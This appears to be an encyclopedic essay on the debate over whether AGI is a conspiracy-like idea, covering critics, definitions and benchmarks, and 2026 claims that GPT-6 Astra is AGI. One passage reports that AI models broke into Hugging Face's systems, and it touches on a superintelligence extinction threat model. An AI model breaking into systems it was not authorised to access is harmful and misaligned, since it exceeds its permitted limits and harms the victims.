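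James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh go further. They discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) and have written an essay accusing its users of conspiracy thinking. They argue that these users lump very different philosophies into one toxic bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley elite. The accusation is too strong, since putting people in an unflattering category does not mean accusing them of a plot. Heaven soon made much the same accusation against the other side.

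### AGI's path from the fringe to the mainstream

Heaven published *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* in October 2025. By then AGI was the stated goal of the largest AI companies, and he wanted to explain how an idea that had recently embarrassed people came to dominate the industry.

He begins the history with Goertzel, whose book and annual conference made AGI look serious. Goertzel also discussed it with Yudkowsky and with the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into both Yudkowsky's research institute and DeepMind. Legg took the term with him to DeepMind, which gave it some legitimacy. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made Yudkowsky's fears respectable.

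The 2024 essay also describes a 2014 article, timed to the release of the film *Transcendence*, in which Stephen Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute around the same time. Morgan Freeman, one of the film's stars, sat on its board, and Elon Musk, who had a cameo, gave it $10 million in its first year.

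This shows how a small group of acquaintances spread the idea of AGI, but not why it caught on when it did. The group was much the same in 2010, when people at conferences rolled their eyes at DeepMind's founders, but the technology has changed since then. Heaven wrote in 2024 that large language models, and ChatGPT in particular, "changed everything" and took AGI from "dirty word to marketing dream". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, says that human-level AGI is no longer "far-fetched speculation". Legg and his colleagues are hardly impartial, but by 2026 they could cite what the machines did as well as who believed in them.

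The early history also includes people who had nothing to sell. In 2000, when there was no AI boom to promote, Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's startup, Webmind, to persuade its staff to stop trying to build AGI, or at least to think hard about making it safe, as Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*.

### The three marks of a conspiracy theory

Heaven says that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to keep people believing when events go against it, the promise of a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks AGI meets almost all of these conditions. He concedes that it is not exactly a conspiracy theory and that the field's technical results are real. He uses the comparison to argue that AGI is a utopian or dystopian fantasy that draws on some very old beliefs.

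He argues that the scheme is flexible because nobody can refute an idea that has no precise, agreed definition. He compares forecasts of AGI to numerologists' dates for the end of the world, because forecasters face no consequences for being wrong and choose a later date. This is true of many forecasts, but people will be able to check some of them, such as Legg's forecast of minimal AGI by 2028.

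Heaven quotes Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy theories in technology circles and calls a hidden truth a fundamental element of conspiracy thinking. Believers in AGI think that its arrival is close and that most people can't see it. Goertzel attributes the doubts to ordinary scepticism about things that don't exist yet. But company heads often say in public that AGI is coming, so this truth is not very well hidden.

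There is much better evidence that AGI's promoters promise salvation. Andreessen has called developing AI "a moral obligation", and the heads of several laboratories have told Heaven that AGI is the way to make the world a better place. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that people had already heard about the computer age and the internet age. Heaven argues that, unlike AGI, computers and the internet existed when people were promoting them.

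The list leaves out the feature most people would put first, a secret plot. People can believe in AGI without thinking that anyone is hiding anything, unlike those who believe that powerful people faked the Moon landings and covered it up. Without the plot, the three marks fit many religions and political movements. They also come close to fitting the search for a cure for cancer, which has slipping deadlines, no single definition of success and an obvious hope of salvation. "Millenarian movement" would have been a more accurate name than "conspiracy theory".

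Heaven also quotes a dissenter, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who says that the article of faith is the denial that AGI is possible. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave a reason for thinking so in a 2014 interview that Heaven quotes in the 2024 essay. She argued that to say computers could never in principle do what people do is to say that human thinking "happens by magic". This is a good answer to people who say AGI is impossible, but it doesn't address the weaker claim that AGI won't arrive soon. Boden herself thought researchers might never find the powerful new ideas they would need.

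The religious comparison can also be applied to the critics. The post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, on a forum for effective altruists, traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarianism to Christian theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether they are correct, and the same goes for the origins of the idea of AGI. An idea's origins are relevant when they are the only grounds for believing it, and they are more relevant to a goal than to a prediction. Gebru and Torres ask whether AGI is worth wanting, so it is reasonable to look at who first wanted it and why.

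### Whether a vague idea can be true

Some people who take AGI seriously share Heaven's complaint about definitions. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* that the word now makes it harder for people to think together about very advanced AI. In one conversation, one person can use it to mean an existing chatbot with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilization on its own, and a third a machine that works exactly like a human brain. She acknowledges that vagueness isn't always a problem.

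Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a new AI safety non-profit, replied to Toner in an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June 2026. The interview covered what might go wrong with the AI companies' plans. Irving argued that AGI can be a destination even if its edges are blurred, and that disputes over those edges grow as it gets closer. A driver a thousand miles from Chicago doesn't need to know where the city ends, and the question comes up only once the suburbs are in sight.

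The first half of this is right, and it answers Heaven's suggestion that an idea without a sharp definition is only a dream. "Middle age" has no sharp definition either, but people still reach it. The second half is weaker. The LessWrong post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* had made a similar argument earlier, and a commenter answered that "people disagree heavily on what the second coming will look like" too. Disagreement about where a boundary lies is a sign that it is close only if there is separate evidence of movement towards it. Drivers get that evidence from a milometer and AI researchers get it from tests of what their systems can do, but people waiting for the second coming have nothing comparable.

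Irving's answer also does not refute most of Toner's point, because she was worried about people misunderstanding each other. Vagueness causes problems for sceptics as well, because if AGI is too ill-defined for anybody to show that it is coming, Heaven cannot show that it isn't.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Heaven presents *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a *New York Times* bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a series of outlandish claims in support of a total ban on AGI. The book does call for a ban, but its subject is superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. A machine that only matched people would already be AGI, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that it would kill everyone.

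They argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than design them part by part, and so cannot choose the aims the systems end up with. They say a superintelligence whose aims differed even slightly from ours would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and people would not survive. Each step can be challenged. The journalist Adam Becker, reviewing the book in The Atlantic, objected that it treats intelligence as a single measurable thing that grows with computing power. But the authors give reasons that a reader can examine and decline to say when superintelligence will arrive, so Heaven's comparison with numerologists doesn't fit them.

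The most alarming part is enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts large concentrations of AI chips under international supervision. If a country violated it by building a data centre and ignored every warning, they would want the other powers to destroy the data centre, even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation. Torres had already criticized Yudkowsky for supporting such strikes. Brennan replies that nearly everything one nuclear power does to another, including helping Ukraine, carries some risk of nuclear war, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research without explaining how to enforce it. This is a fair point about consistency, but risking nuclear war makes sense only to someone already convinced that the alternative is probably extinction, which most governments are not.

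Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, thinks the book gets the subject all wrong. So two of the people in Heaven's account of AGI's origins disagree about whether AGI should exist.

### Money and the people "pulling the levers"

Heaven claims that belief in AGI has done practical harm by propping up the value of some of the world's largest companies, justifying enormous spending on data centres and power plants, and distorting regulation and foreign policy. Lawmakers may write rules for a machine that does not exist and neglect the machines that do, and a government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest has a reason to cut corners. He closes by suggesting that if anybody is in control, it is the people promoting AGI.

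This supplies the plot that was missing from his three marks, but it changes the subject, because the conspirators are now the believers themselves and they act in public. Companies that raise money by promising AGI are doing what companies usually do. It would be fraud if they privately thought the promise was empty, but Heaven doesn't accuse them of that. Sutskever, for one, seemed sincere, and he left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found a company devoted to safe superintelligence.

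Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a narrower and more convincing case in *The Myth of AGI*, published by Tech Policy Press. They argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that suit the finances of those who offer them, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", but a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI exactly, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition would settle a contractual dispute, but it would exclude a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away and might include a mediocre one with enough advertising. Bender and Hanna also think "AGI" is now used to evoke something of awesome power, as "AI" was before marketers overused it.

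In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anybody to speed the industry along. Its footnote cites Heaven's 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had just left Google to warn about AI. Kanta Dihal told Heaven in 2024 that boasting about a superintelligent creation is good for business.

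AI companies no doubt benefit from talk of AGI. That is a good reason to discount what they say about their own products, but it is not evidence that the products are weak. Sunscreen manufacturers benefit from the belief that sunlight causes skin cancer, and sunlight does cause skin cancer. The way to check such a claim is to ask people who don't profit from it. Krueger is useful here because he takes the dangers of AGI seriously and also calls the industry's talk about it a distraction. Lawmakers can accept both views and require companies to show that their systems are safe, without relying on the companies' account of the future.

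### How readers received the article

The French writer Hubert Guillaud's *Intelligence artificielle générale* (2025) summarized the article at length and approvingly. It kept Heaven's concession that AGI is not quite a conspiracy theory, though its headline calls AGI the tech world's conspiracist delusion. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) reprinted extracts, and the rest of its title calls this fear "just another conspiracy theory". Heaven had criticized the hopes for AGI as much as the fears, but the new title mentions only the fears and omits his hedging.

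Mind Matters welcomed the article as a corrective, and the trade publication Machine Learning Times reprinted it. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, and its writers have long argued that machines cannot match the human mind. Heaven's argument doesn't depend on that claim. MIT Technology Review reissued the article as an ebook in January 2026.

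Other writers reached similar conclusions. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and international security, wrote in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that the intense excitement made him suspicious and that definitions were "all over the map". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticized technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Yudkowsky's visit to Webmind in 2000 fits that view poorly, because he told the story to an AI company that had not asked to hear it.

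The complaint that AGI talk is a distraction has also lasted. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Data centres are hard to treat as a present-day harm separate from AGI forecasts, because companies are building so many of them partly to reach AGI. Anyone who wants fewer of them therefore has to dispute the forecasts as well as object to the electricity costs.

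## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived, and how the magazine's arguments fare

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within a week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the release the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that "AGI has arrived." Brockman presented his claim as a personal view: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

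Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) from the AGI Society, which runs the annual conference that Ben Goertzel launched in 2008. Brockman did not use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which ties AGI to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. He sells Astra, and Huang sells the chips that such models run on, which is a reason to check their claims against somebody else's definition.

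### Two attempts to measure AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid that separates narrow AI systems from general ones and grades their performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the lowest general grade.

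The grid separates human-like machines from superhuman ones, which Heaven's 2020 explainer had conflated. It also makes whether a system is AGI a less interesting question than which grade it gets, because the researchers had already put ChatGPT on the scale in 2023. Grading Astra still requires choosing the tasks, which the paper left for later, and a percentile among skilled adults means little unless one knows which tasks they were doing.

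*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) does supply tasks for testing whether an AI is an AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The researchers took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of human test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and an AGI would score 100%.

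GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could retain new information from one day to the next without outside help.

The breakdown is more useful than the total. A machine that scored 90% with a zero for memory would be highly capable but remember nothing from one day to the next, and an employer would want to know that before using it. The equal weights are also arbitrary, and the theory describes how abilities vary among people, so it is weak evidence that the same ten cover everything that matters in a machine. Still, the list lets believers and sceptics specify where they disagree. Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network pioneer who is far more worried than Marcus about AI's power, both put their names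 to it.

### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

The AGI Society set out to compare Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, and stated first that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The tests require very different abilities. Turing's imitation game requires conversation that could pass for a person's. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The Wozniak Coffee Test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a model with no body could not attempt it, even if it did very well at Turing's game. Nilsson's Employment Test requires machines to do the jobs that people ordinarily do.

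Marcus pointed to another test in his response to Huang. He and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Very few people could manage eight, so a machine could do everything a typical adult does, equally well, and still fail the test.

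Some researchers think the bar for AGI is much lower. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told him that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that early language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can take on an open-ended range of others. In people, language is separable from other abilities, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave their mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas says language models have no such clean separation.

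Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read much less, and would learn better. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Astra is therefore AGI by Agüera y Arcas's standard, as its predecessors would be, but not by Bach's, and the two could disagree about this even if they agreed on all of its test scores.

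The scores depend on how the tester sets up the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The ARC Prize organization, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% using its standard software, which treats every company's model alike. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

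The lower figure is better for comparing companies, but the higher one seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do, because human players can remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

People may also be talking about different machines. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the two executives' remarks, and many readers probably took it as support for them. But OpenAI says that a stronger internal model found the proof and that Astra only helped formalize and verify it. The AGI Society notes that one system may not be able to do everything that several can do between them. Heaven made much the same distinction in 2020 between one algorithm and one brain.

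A proof of a famous theorem is also weak evidence that Legg's "minimal AGI" has arrived. Minimal AGI has to be dependable at the ordinary tasks that most people can typically do, and hardly anyone can prove such a theorem.

### What the magazine published in 2026

MIT Technology Review stayed sceptical, though its sharpest pieces came from outside contributors. In September Gebru and Bender questioned several hacking incidents and the summer's mathematical results. Anthropic had said in April that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Gebru and Bender argued that these were security failures, and that phrases such as "rogue model" make a product sound powerful while shifting blame from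 the company that built it to the product itself.

They are right that if a company's software breaks into somebody else's computers, the company should answer for it, whatever one thinks about machine minds. That doesn't mean the software was unimpressive. Poor security and a capable model can easily occur together, and the model still has to find the weakness that poor security leaves open.

The magazine's own reporting on mathematics had a different tone. MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントが ミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、 人間の数学者に残る役割は？*, from its Japanese edition, treats Navier–Stokes as solved, and its headline includes the question of what role is left for human mathematicians. Two mathematicians had spent a year on the problem with publicly available models and fallen short of a full solution. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars and finished in days. The article raises the concern that only companies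 with that kind of money will be able to tackle the hardest problems, which would make little sense if the results were mostly marketing.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who are rivals and in some cases enemies, all endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI down. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* calls their sudden agreement unnatural. It says the hacking incidents point to defective, badly trained models rather than ones that are too clever, and asks whether the executives want to reduce risk or to limit the damage to their own companies.

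It is fair to ask whether AI executives' statements are advertising, but risky to ask it every time. If promises of wonders, warnings of disaster and calls for a slowdown are all advertising, then nothing an executive could do would count against the theory. Heaven complained in 2025 that belief in AGI was flexible enough to survive any evidence, and suspicion of the industry can become just as flexible.

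### Whether language models reason

The magazine's most substantial argument of the autumn came from Thore Graepel, a leading member of the team behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Graepel warned readers not to be fooled, arguing that language models do not reason. *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, covers his argument and the dispute that followed.

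Graepel starts from the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game, which looked so strange that some viewers suspected a bug. AlphaGo's neural network, trained on human games, suggested what a strong player might do, and it gave this move odds of about one in 10,000. A separate search then explored thousands of branches and found that the move led to a good position. Graepel compares the two parts to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2". In his view, a language model is an extremely well-trained System 1. When it writes out its reasoning step by step, it is still predicting the next word, but for longer.

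He lists three faults in such a model. It keeps no explicit record of what it believes, how confident it is and which questions remain open. It does not separate its knowledge from how it uses that knowledge. And the reasoning it writes down is often made up afterwards, so in medicine or engineering nobody can trace a mistake to its source. He wants systems that do keep an explicit record and have an independent judge decide, at each step, whether the evidence justifies changing it.

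David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected that people have all three faults too, and asked whether he could reason by that standard. Graepel replied that people don't reason well unaided either, but do better with pen and paper, and better still when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud answered that one could presumably give language models similar tools.

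Duvenaud made the stronger argument in this exchange, and the ARC-AGI-3 result supports him. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning between requests, with no change to the model. Keeping that reasoning falls far short of the open ledger of beliefs that Graepel has in mind, but the result suggests that builders can add some of what a model lacks without changing the model itself.

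Graepel's case is stronger if it is about trust instead of reasoning. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, so it matters little to them if the author's account of finding it is unreliable. A doctor cannot check a diagnosis in the same way. One of Graepel's critics online admitted that he would not yet let a language model decide his medical treatment, but he blamed current training methods and expected the problem to go away. Graepel thinks only a different design will fix it, and he has left Google DeepMind to start a company to build one. Heaven asks who profits from talk of AGI, and the same question applies to Graepel, whose company could benefit if people believe that AGI has not arrived.

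### Heaven's 2025 argument a year later

Heaven's complaint that AGI has no agreed finish line has held up best. Even the AGI Society, which has more reason than most to want one, says there isn't one. His stronger point, that nobody can refute so vague an idea, now applies only to some claims. Huang's announcement can't be refuted, for the reason Heaven gave, but a claim that a model meets the ten-part definition of October 2025 can be, since GPT-5 failed it. Geoffrey Irving's reply, that a destination can be real even if its edges are blurred, also looks better now that people are arguing about a particular model.

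Later results have counted against the expectation that progress was running out. GPT-5 had a lukewarm reception two months before Heaven's article came out, and many people took this as a sign that language models were levelling off. A year later Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, according to results the AGI Society collected. In October OpenAI released 372 papers of mathematical results at once, so many that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave the event a name in *The Mathocalypse*.

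Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic tool of signal processing, but it improves on the usual method so slightly that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He thinks that people who harp on the lack of practical use misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release because "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", which is an objection to manners and priorities and does not dispute that the work was done.

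*MIT Technology Review Highlights AI-Designed Viruses and Limits of AI Reasoning* (2026), a news digest, relays the magazine's view that AI agents are not yet creative enough for innovative, open-ended AI research. If so, AI that rapidly improves itself may take longer to arrive than some expect. This claim is narrower than saying that AI progress has stalled in general, and it should be clear within a year or two whether it is right.

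Heaven's article repeats a quip that AGI must always be six months to a year away, because a later date would not excite investors and an earlier one would require the machine to exist. Huang and Brockman now say that AGI does exist, so the quip no longer fits. A cynic could apply it to superintelligence instead, with some justification, since Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence.

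### "Super Intelligence"

At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump argued for calling frontier AI, the most advanced systems that already exist, "super intelligence" and told world leaders that whoever wins it, wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objected that such language misdirects public concern and derails law and policy. Sinha recalls that Marvin Minsky called "intelligence" a suitcase word, meaning one that covers many unrelated mental processes. Sinha also borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, that things can share a name because of overlapping similarities even if no single feature is common to them all. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has treated privacy this way, and Sinha thinks regulators could do the same with AI. If Sinha is right, lawmakers do not need the single definition that Heaven and many others have looked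 for.
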